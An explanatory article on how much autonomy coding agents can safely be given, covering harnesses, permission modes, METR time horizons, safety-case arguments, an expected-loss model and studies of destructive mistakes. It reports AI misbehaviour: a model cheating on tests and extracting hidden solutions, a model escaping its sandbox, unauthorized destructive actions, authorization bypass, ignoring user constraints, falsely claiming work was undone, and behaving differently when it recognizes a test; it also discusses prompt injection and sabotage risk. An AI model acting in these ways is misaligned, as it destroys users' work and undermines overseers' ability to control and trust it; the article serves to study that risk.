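# Model capability and how much autonomy a coding agent can safely be given

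## What a coding agent is and what it means to give it autonomy

A coding agent is a language model plus the software that lets it read files, run commands and work through a task over several steps. If a programmer asks an ordinary chatbot about a bug, it replies with text and the programmer applies the fix. A coding agent edits the files and runs the tests itself. Programmers mostly use agents to write and repair software, but an agent with a command line can also delete a folder, query a customer database or publish a new version of a website.

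Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenHands. The harness supplies the tools, prompts the user for approval and runs the commands, while the model picks the next step. Anthropic's glossary makes this distinction, defining Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The distinction matters for safety because a safeguard can be in either the model or the harness. A well-behaved model may never issue a command to delete a folder, and a harness can block such a command if the model does issue it.

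### One request through the loop

Suppose a programmer opens a terminal in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests", an example that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks into six steps. Before the first step, the harness assembles a prompt. In Codex CLI, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the prompt contains standing instructions, definitions of the tools the model may request, a description of which folders are writable and when to ask for permission, the current folder, and finally the programmer's sentence. The harness sends the prompt to the model as a web request.

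The model can either return a final message or request a tool call. Here it requests a call to run the test suite in this folder. The request is only structured text naming a tool and a command, and nothing on the machine has changed yet.

Next the harness checks the request. Claude Code compares it with the user's rules, starting with those that forbid an action, then those that require asking the user, then those that allow it, and applies the first rule that matches. Many users put routine test commands on the allow list. If no rule matches, the session's general setting determines whether the harness stops to ask the user.

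Once the command has cleared the check, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the conversation back to the model. The model now has the error message and requests a search for the relevant source files. It then requests to read them, edit the faulty one and run the tests again, and the harness handles each request in the same way. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool request. According to Bolin, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

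Usually, the model runs on a provider's servers and the commands run on the programmer's own machine. Anthropic says that Claude Code in a terminal can run any command the user could. A remote model can therefore delete local files, and whenever the agent reads a local file, the contents go to the provider as part of the next prompt. This also makes prompt injection possible, where somebody plants instructions in a file or web page, and the agent reads them into its prompt and may follow them. Both companies also offer sessions in which the commands run on cloud machines. Anthropic's version works on a fresh copy of the repository (the project's code and its history) and doesn't use the user's laptop.

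### Steps of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or check its work. Most harnesses offer some version of the following levels, shown with the nearest Claude Code settings.

| Step | What happens before a person looks | Nearest setting in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | The agent explores the project and writes a plan | Plan mode |
| Approve each action | The agent reads freely and stops before edits and most commands | Manual mode |
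| Approve by category | The agent carries out kinds of action the user cleared in advance and asks about the rest | Accept-edits mode, or allow rules for named commands |
| Unattended in a sandbox | The agent does everything, inside an isolated environment | Bypass-permissions mode in a container without internet access |
| Unattended with real credentials | The agent does everything, with the user's own accounts and keys | Bypass-permissions mode on the user's own machine, against Anthropic's advice |

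The steps are less clearly separated in practice than in a table. Even in plan mode, the agent runs shell commands to explore a project and holds back only the edits.

Claude Code's current default fits none of the rows. Interactive sessions in recent versions start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews most commands in place of the person. By default, the classifier blocks several dozen kinds of action, including production deployments, forced overwrites of shared code history, and scripts that the agent downloads and runs in one step. It lets the agent install a project's declared dependencies and push changes to the repository it is working in. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the person for approval. Commands still run under the user's own account unless the user adds a sandbox, so a newcomer who changes no settings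 starts nearer to the last row than to the second. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". It withholds the mode from older models such as Opus 4.5 but offers it for Haiku 5.5, a recent member of its smallest model family, so availability depends on a model's generation rather than its size.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, says people usually give up approving each action because of approval fatigue, in which every approval feels the same after enough prompts, whatever it approves. His scale has six levels, from a tool that only suggests changes to a manager agent that assigns work to other agents and calls a person when something fails. The top two levels describe how many agents run at once rather than how much autonomy each one has. Osmani ties the right level to risk, how easily somebody can undo the work, and the evidence available for checking it. He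 would give an agent more autonomy on a payment system with strong tests and a clean way to reverse changes than on documentation where nobody has a correct version to compare against. He also warns teams against treating a high autonomy level as proof of capability.

### Permissions are a separate setting

Permissions are the files, commands, networks and credentials that an agent can technically use. Product terminology often mixes them up with autonomy. Claude Code's "permission modes", for example, mostly set how often the agent must ask. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes these modes, which control whether the agent asks before an action, from the sandbox and any outer isolation, which control what the action can reach once it runs.

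An agent can have a lot of autonomy and few permissions, or the reverse. One that runs all night unwatched in a sealed container, with a throwaway copy of the code, has high autonomy but narrow permissions. An agent that stops for approval at every command has almost no autonomy, but its permissions are very wide if it runs on the laptop of an engineer who is logged in to the production database. One careless approval there could do more damage than the whole night's work in the container.

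An instruction in the conversation is weaker than either setting. If a user types "don't push", auto mode's classifier treats that as a reason to block a push, but only if the instruction is still in the conversation it rereads. When a conversation gets too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit the instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee. The technical limits also have gaps. According to Bolin, Codex CLI's sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and add-on tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

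### Measuring capability

Capability means how difficult and how long a task a model can complete, not how well the model behaves while completing it. The simplest measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically checked tasks, and the score is the share the model completes. The score depends on how hard the chosen tasks are, and it stops being informative once models solve nearly all of them.

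*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, converts task results into time. METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of its tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each model on the same tasks, normally six times per task, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

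A two-hour time horizon means that a model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human two hours. It measures task difficulty and doesn't show that the model can safely run alone for two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is much shorter when higher reliability is required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, on an earlier version of METR's tasks.

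Horizons have still grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the Opus estimate was 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours on a suite where only five of 228 tasks were that long.

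The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR did not endorse any of those values.

METR's revised measurement, released on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is second-hand and round. Results were much weaker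 on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from inside AI companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview at four hours for the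 same success rate.

Part of that gap comes from how human task times are measured. METR's human testers come to each task without background, as a new hire would, and Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Four hours is 15 times the OpenAI figure and about 27 times the Google one, so the difference in speed probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Naam reports wider gaps, of 33 and 41 times, but these are measured against horizons estimated from a general index of model capability. His figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI also rests on his own correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark horizon seems best read as an optimistic estimate when deciding whether to leave an agent alone with real work. It also doesn't show how much damage a failure does, since a run that gives up and a run that wipes the folder both count as a task not completed.

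### Three distinctions between models

The advice to "use a small local model instead" combines three choices that a user can make separately. The first is the model's size, measured by its number of parameters, which are the numerical values it learns in training. Size predicts capability only roughly. The second is whether the model is proprietary, meaning the developer keeps the parameters private, or open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The third is whether the model runs on someone else's hardware (remote) or the user's own (local).

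Models exist in most combinations of small or large, open-weight or proprietary, and local or remote. Haiku 5.5 is small for a commercial model, and it is proprietary and remote. When METR tests open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3, it looks for an outside provider to run them, so they are remote. Raschka, in *Using Local Coding Agents*, connects open-weight models on his own machine to Claude Code or Codex, so the whole loop stays on one computer. A company with enough hardware can do the same with a large open-weight model. Proprietary models seldom run locally, because the developer would have to hand over the parameters.

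Raschka's setup also shows that the model and the harness can be chosen independently. Moving the model onto the laptop means that prompts no longer go to a provider, but the harness still runs commands on the same laptop with the same permissions as before.

### The question

Views differ on how much autonomy a coding agent can safely be given, and on whether that amount should rise or fall as the model becomes more capable. One view is that a stronger model can do more harm and should have less freedom, so a small model running on the user's own machine is safer. Another is that stronger models make fewer errors and should therefore have more freedom. A third is that the agent's permissions matter more than which model it runs on.

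## Why a stronger model might need more limits, or fewer

### Risk rises with capability

Anthropic, which sells AI models, has given an unusually direct statement of the argument for tighter limits on stronger ones. Its *System Card* (April 2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. According to the card, the model was Anthropic's best-aligned (the closest in behaviour to what the company intends) on nearly every measure, "by a significant margin", but probably also carries more alignment-related risk than any other model Anthropic had released.

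Anthropic explains how a model can be more careful and also more dangerous by comparing it to a mountaineering guide. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts. The wider scope and greater skill "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

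The card gives three reasons why this applies to models. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a misaligned intention, which may come only from a dangerous misunderstanding of the user's request. It also tends to complete tasks in ways that an average user finds less intuitive, so casual checking catches fewer problems. Finally, people can productively give it more autonomy and more powerful tools, so they have an incentive to watch it less closely.

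The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* summarizes the problem by saying that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. That covers only the first reason. The other two concern the people around the model, in the same way that much of the seasoned guide's extra danger comes from the climbs clients ask for. This fits Anthropic's tests of the model's own tendencies, in which every version of Mythos Preview that the company used looked less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the added risk to the model's greater capability and the new uses that come with it.

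Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applies this reasoning to the company's own systems. It considers whether a model with wide access inside an organization might tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Harm occurs only if the model attempts a harmful action and succeeds, so Anthropic assesses the two separately, using evidence about the model's behaviour for the attempt and evidence about monitoring and security for its success.

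In the update, Anthropic says it would consider this kind of harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people reviewed all their work closely. The likelihood would be higher if models did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, and would depend on how prone the models were to bad behaviour and how well people monitored them. Mythos Preview was closer to the second case. Staff used it extensively as an autonomous agent, with enough access that Anthropic couldn't dismiss any of the six routes to harm it examined by arguing that the model lacked the opportunity.

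Anthropic had moderate confidence that the model wouldn't attempt any of them. It was less confident than it had been about earlier models, partly because greater skill at covert behaviour makes the tests less trustworthy. It rated each mitigating factor, including its safeguards, as weak or moderate. One moderate factor was that staff still reviewed the model's research, but Anthropic expects that protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people trust them more. It judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic concludes that safeguards have to improve faster as capability grows, since a much stronger model with the same tendencies would carry more risk.

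These are a developer's judgments about sabotage inside an AI company, and they don't give a rate that a programmer could apply to an agent running on a laptop. The distinction between attempting sabotage and succeeding at it is still useful in that setting. The concern has also continued beyond that one model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, and cited "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

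### Too weak to do the harm

If risk rises with capability, a sufficiently weak model should be safe whatever it tries to do. Researchers call this the inability argument. It comes from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments for AI into four kinds by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), may be in jail (control), or may simply not steal (trustworthiness). Alternatively, the head of a security service may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference).

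An inability argument has to show that a system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. Testers first list the ways the system, or someone using it, could cause the harm. They then design safe substitute tasks that any system capable of the real plan could do. They train the system on human demonstrations of those tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and check that it still fails. Clymer and colleagues also want a wide margin of safety, because better surrounding software can make a model more capable after testing. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further.

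They rate this kind of argument as strong evidence, but think it doesn't extend far to more powerful systems, because a system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers will likewise probably rely on inability at first and need other arguments once their systems cross dangerous-capability thresholds.

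For coding agents, the inability argument works much better for harms that take skill to cause. A small model that can't find a flaw in its container can't escape by exploiting one, however badly it behaves. But deleting a production database may take a single command, and any model that can use a command line can issue it. Clymer and colleagues were writing about catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and their example routes to one take considerable skill, while most of the accidents a programmer worries about take very little.

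### Competence earns freedom

People who would give stronger models more freedom argue for requiring fewer approvals when a model makes fewer mistakes, because each approval then prevents less harm but takes just as much of someone's time.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its greatest alignment-related risk, but it also gave the model more autonomy. Anthropic says the model reached "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" in early internal use, so staff used it more broadly than earlier models, often with more access and less frequent human interaction. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that the model made the familiar overeager mistakes, reportedly less often than ever before, though this summary relies on Anthropic's account. Anthropic also reports that the later Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and was much less likely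 than any predecessor to leave flawed code unreported.

Academic scales of autonomy show a similar progression. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers classify agents, describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues in which AI systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their general capabilities advance. The scale describes how much autonomy becomes possible, and showing that people should allow it takes a further argument.

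When a model is given more autonomy because of its good record, it starts working under conditions that the record doesn't cover. A thousand clean runs in a test folder show little about what the same model would do with access to a live system and a harder assignment. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos Preview. It recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions, and it admits that it didn't know how much risk those versions posed when it first deployed them. Its automated tests had struggled to imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents occurred.

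Anthropic took a position between the two arguments. It kept using the model widely, but urged outside partners not to deploy it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. It had also, for the first time, held a new model back from its internal coding tools for a 24-hour alignment check. Staff could start using earlier models as soon as routine evaluations during training were satisfactory.

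### Autonomy as a design choice

Both arguments base the right amount of autonomy on capability, but one concludes that a more capable model should have more autonomy and the other that it should have less. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead treat the amount of autonomy as the developer's decision. They point out that even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

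To illustrate, they describe one agent handling the same request at five levels, with its model, tools and computer kept the same. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out.

| User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports on request |
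| Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| Approver | The agent decides almost everything and stops only for obstacles, such as a missing password, or for consequential actions |
| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

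These are untested sketches, but they show that a developer can move between the levels without changing the model. Feng and colleagues also describe the reverse, an agent that does many sums unsupervised but can use only a calculator. It is much like the agent that runs overnight in a sealed container.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a review procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-step scale, and the rating sets a ceiling on its autonomy. Advanced coding agents are on the fourth step, which would at most let them pursue a goal within fixed constraints without approval for each action. The reviewers then consider the possible impact, who is accountable for the agent's actions, and whether people can undo them. Zheng and colleagues count a change committed to a code repository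 as reversible, but not a control command sent to a chemical process. If the risk is unacceptable, the reviewers choose a lower level of autonomy, and if even the lowest is too risky, the developers must redesign the application. A weaker system with a narrow enough scope may therefore get more freedom than a stronger one.

Other frameworks also tie the need for control to autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and requires stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) rejects full autonomy altogether, on the grounds that people give up more control with every increase in a system's autonomy.

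Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, so the two aren't completely separate. In the test they propose, an evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds user involvement until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs determines its autonomy level. If two agents had the same design, the one with the stronger model would need less help and would get a higher level. The researchers also acknowledge that a user's intervention can make the result worse, for instance when the material is too complicated for the user to follow.

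A developer who knows that autonomy is adjustable still has to estimate the possible downsides of each level before choosing one.

### One formula for the three arguments

The cost of letting an agent work can be written as an expected loss, the average over many repetitions of the same work:

Expected loss = number of tasks × unsafe-attempt rate × chance that an attempt does damage × size of the loss

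The unsafe-attempt rate is the share of tasks in which the agent attempts something harmful or unauthorized, successfully or not. The formula's two middle factors correspond to the attempt and the success in Anthropic's risk assessment. Unlike that assessment, the formula also accounts for the volume of work, the harm from each failure, and honest mistakes.

The user makes this calculation separately for each kind of harm and adds the results. Mistakes, overreach (unauthorized actions taken to complete a task the user requested) and prompt injection differ in their rates and typical losses, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

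| Factor | How a stronger model may change it | What the user can set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | People give it more work because it completes more | How much work to hand over |
| Unsafe-attempt rate | Falls if the model makes fewer mistakes, but harder assignments may raise it | Which model to use, what to ask of it and what material it reads |
| Chance that an attempt does damage | Rises with skill at getting around obstacles | Approvals, blocked commands and isolation |
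| Size of the loss | Rises if the model can cause harms that a weaker one can't, or if people give it wider access | Credentials, production access and backups |

The competence argument is about the unsafe-attempt rate. The inability argument is about the chance of damage, which is zero for harms the model can't cause. The guide comparison involves all the factors, since better judgment lowers one of them while greater skill and harder climbs raise the others. The design-choice argument applies to the right-hand column.

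Multiplying averages also assumes that unsafe attempts are no more common on tasks where they would do more damage. That may be too optimistic, because Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's concerning actions came mostly when it hit technical obstacles. If a company's hardest jobs involve its most valuable systems, unsafe attempts will be concentrated where they do the most damage, and the average loss will be higher than the formula gives.

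### A worked example

All the figures below are invented. They show how the factors combine and are not estimates for any real model.

| Case | Tasks | Unsafe-attempt rate | Chance of damage | Loss each time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, narrow access | 100 | 2% | 20% | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Strong model, narrow access | 100 | 0.2% | 80% | $5,000 | $800 |
| Weak model, production access | 500 | 2% | 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
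| Strong model, production access | 500 | 0.2% | 80% | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Weak model, sandbox | 500 | 2% | 20% | $500 | $1,000 |
| Strong model, sandbox | 500 | 0.2% | 80% | $500 | $400 |

In the first row, 100 tasks at a rate of 2% produce two unsafe attempts on average. A fifth of those do damage, so the average is 0.4 damaging events. At $5,000 each, they cost $2,000. The strong model makes a tenth as many unsafe attempts, but each is four times as likely to do damage, so the average cost is $800.

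With equal access, the strong model's expected loss is always 40% of the weak model's, regardless of the number of tasks or the size of each loss. This result depends on the assumed drop in unsafe attempts. If the strong model's rate were 0.5% instead of 0.2%, the two expected losses would be equal, and at any higher rate the strong model's would be larger.

Users may give the stronger model more access, though. Suppose a team keeps the weak model away from production but lets the strong one work there, and gives the strong one five times as much work. The team's expected loss rises from $2,000 to $80,000, even though the strong model is safer on any given task. Using the better model divides the expected loss by 2.5, but the extra work and the more valuable target together multiply it by 100.

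A sandbox that limits each loss to $500 cuts the strong model's expected loss over the same 500 tasks to $400. That is a 200-fold reduction, compared with 2.5-fold from choosing the better model. This supports the view that permissions matter more than the model, but only to the extent that the invented figures are realistic and the sandbox works.

### When the sandbox fails

Now suppose that the strong model, unlike the weak one, is skilled enough to escape the sandbox, as an early version of Mythos Preview did when a tester told it to try. If an escape happens once in a million tasks and causes a $10 million loss, it adds $5,000 to the expected loss over 500 tasks (500 × 0.000001 × $10,000,000). The strong model's total expected loss is then $5,400, compared with $1,000 for the weak model in the same sandbox.

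Very few users would see this cost. If 2,000 teams each ran 500 tasks, a million in total, then on average one team would lose $10 million and the other 1,999 would have only the ordinary sandbox losses, which average $400. Almost every team would correctly report that the strong model had caused it less damage than the weak model would have. But the one $10 million loss would make the strong model's average loss across all the teams higher than the weak model's.

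Testing has the same problem. If an agent completes 500 independent tasks without an escape, we can be 95% confident only that the true escape rate is below about 0.6% (by a standard statistical rule, three divided by the number of tasks). Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs, all under conditions like those of real use. Clymer and colleagues call rare inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically "black swans". These inputs can be too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to occur once many people use the system.

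Expected loss may also understate how much a rare disaster matters to whoever suffers it. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million on a task has the same expected value as a certain charge of $10 per task, but a small company could pay the charge and would be bankrupted by the disaster. Clymer and colleagues recommend using a risk matrix, as aviation regulators do. This is a grid of likelihood against severity in which the acceptable probability falls as the outcome gets worse. Under such a rule, a company might reject the stronger model for a particular job even if that model's expected loss were lower than the weaker one's.

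However, most of the strong model's total depends on the escape rate, which is a guess. At one in 100 million, the escape would add only $50, and the strong model would again be cheaper. The two models cost the same at a rate of about one in eight million. No single team could measure a rate that low. But a team can reduce what an escape would cost without knowing the rate, for example by keeping valuable credentials off the machine that hosts the sandbox.

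## Whether stronger models make fewer damaging mistakes

The argument for giving stronger models more freedom depends on their making fewer damaging mistakes. A mistake here means that the agent misreads the situation and breaks something while trying to do what the user asked. Knowingly exceeding the task is a different problem, called overreaching.

### Small error rates on long tasks

A coding agent can take hundreds of steps to finish a task. If each step is right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the result, the agent has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 steps without a mistake.

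| Error rate per step | No error in 20 steps | No error in 100 steps | No error in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

A model with a tenth of the error rate can take ten times as many steps at the same risk. With a 1% chance of error per step, a model has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. At 0.1% per step, it has about the same chance of getting through 1,000. A user who switches to the better model and gives it tasks ten times as long therefore faces the same risk of an error in each task.

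The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never repaired, which is too pessimistic for much coding work. When an agent writes a faulty line, a test fails and the agent fixes the line. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports running models many times on the same tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from GitHub. Runs that took more actions than usual for a task scored about as well as runs that took fewer, which suggests that extra steps don't simply add chances to fail.

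The arithmetic fits deletions better, because a later step can't undo a deletion without a backup. If one command in 10,000 destroys something valuable, a task of 500 commands has about a 5% chance of a loss.

### Destructive actions across Claude generations

Anthropic built a test of destructive behaviour for Claude Mythos Preview. The agent starts partway through a job in a simulated production system, and the user asks it to finish. The job is difficult to complete without side effects, time is short, and nobody is available to answer questions. A second model generates the output of each command, so nothing real can break. The agent fails if it takes a destructive action that nobody authorized, or if it is "ineffective", which means it gives up before looking properly for a safe solution.

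*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page from an online wiki about the system card, lists total failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The wiki's *Overview* wrongly describes this as a fall in destructive actions from 25% to 0.8%. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective another 0.5%, which includes runs in which it gave up too soon. A model could therefore lower its total failure rate just by being more persistent, without taking fewer destructive actions.

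These rates come from a test built to provoke the behaviour, so they don't mean that Opus 4.5 broke something in a quarter of its ordinary jobs. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. External testers separately asked an early version of Mythos Preview to tell records of real use from test records, and it was right 78% of the time. Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, so recognizing tests may make both models look safer but probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

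Anthropic's second test is closer to real work. The company collected internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs. It cut each session off just before that action and had both models choose the next step. According to the wiki, Mythos Preview chose a destructive step in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. These rates are far above normal because every session had already gone wrong once. The rate fell by roughly half, a smaller improvement than in the simulated test, where total failures fell to a tenth. Anthropic warns that the size of the difference depends heavily on which sessions it used.

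Later models haven't continued the fall steadily. Opus 4.8 was less reckless than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic found it similar to Mythos Preview on most alignment measures, though it is a less capable model overall. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, its most capable model, showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. These comparisons mostly concern alignment in general, which includes more than destructive mistakes.

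Capability may not be the main cause of the improvement. In Anthropic's simulated test, the final version of Mythos Preview did better than an early version. The most severe incidents in internal use also came before the training changes that were most effective against them. Training a model specifically to avoid reckless actions can make such actions less frequent without making the model much more capable. A strong model without this training might not show the same improvement.

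### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

A comparison across companies gives a more mixed result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other consists of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The study left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in them.

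The researchers defined twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task. They ran each task five times.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. They reworded the instructions, altered data formats and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how well it does.
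- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, such as changing a booking without authorization, and how serious the violation is.

The score for consistency of results on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its user knows what to expect.

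Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed tasks they had solved on another run, and many still did worse when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The scoring rule may also contribute, since a weak model that always fails a hard task counts as perfectly consistent.

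The overall score leaves out safety, the group of measures most directly related to damaging mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues report it separately because an average would hide rare disasters. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable model from each company had the best safety record. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Reliability has therefore lagged mainly in consistency and in knowing when a run will fail.

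It is uncertain how far this carries over to coding agents. Neither benchmark tests software repair, each model ran in only one harness per benchmark, and a language model judged the violations.

### Whether errors become harder to predict

Consistency matters because a user can prepare for a mistake that an agent makes the same way every time. Hägele and colleagues studied this by dividing a model's error into two parts, bias and variance:

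Error = bias² + variance

If a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times and gives the same wrong answer each time, its error is all bias, but if its answers vary, much of the error is variance. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

In tests of Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the share of a model's error that came from variance grew as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. This was true even among runs of the same task. Longer runs scored about as well as shorter ones, but they failed in more varied ways.

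In the open-weight Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the researchers call the trend on hard questions noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors in total, and they improved fastest on the hardest questions. The comparison used multiple-choice questions and models of at most 32 billion parameters, so applying it to today's largest coding agents is a guess. The result on hard questions does agree with the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that smaller models are often more consistent.

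If the pattern holds for coding agents, a weak agent might mishandle the same kind of file every time, and its user could add a rule against that. A strong agent might fail only once in 500 runs but differently each time, which leaves its user no specific behavior to block. Running the task again often fixes a wrong answer, and Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made errors more consistent, but neither method can restore a file after the agent has deleted the only copy.

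### What users report

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected failures from ordinary use. They started with 16,586 GitHub issues (public problem reports) from 13 repositories for coding models and tools, including Claude Code and Code Llama. They used votes from three language models to select the reports that described a safety failure, which left 789. Three people then read those reports and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had caused no operational harm, leaving 547 confirmed incidents.

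An incident could have several labels, so the shares below overlap.

| Label | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 221 | 40.4% | A user told the agent only to add code, but it edited a configuration file and the system wouldn't start |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | An agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, the product of 23 days' work |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | An agent left its permitted folder and changed files in another project |
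| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | An agent repeatedly claimed to have undone a change that was still there |

Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" for any claim the agent had no evidence for, whatever the cause. The label for constraint violations covers both an agent that lost track of an instruction and one that overrode it.

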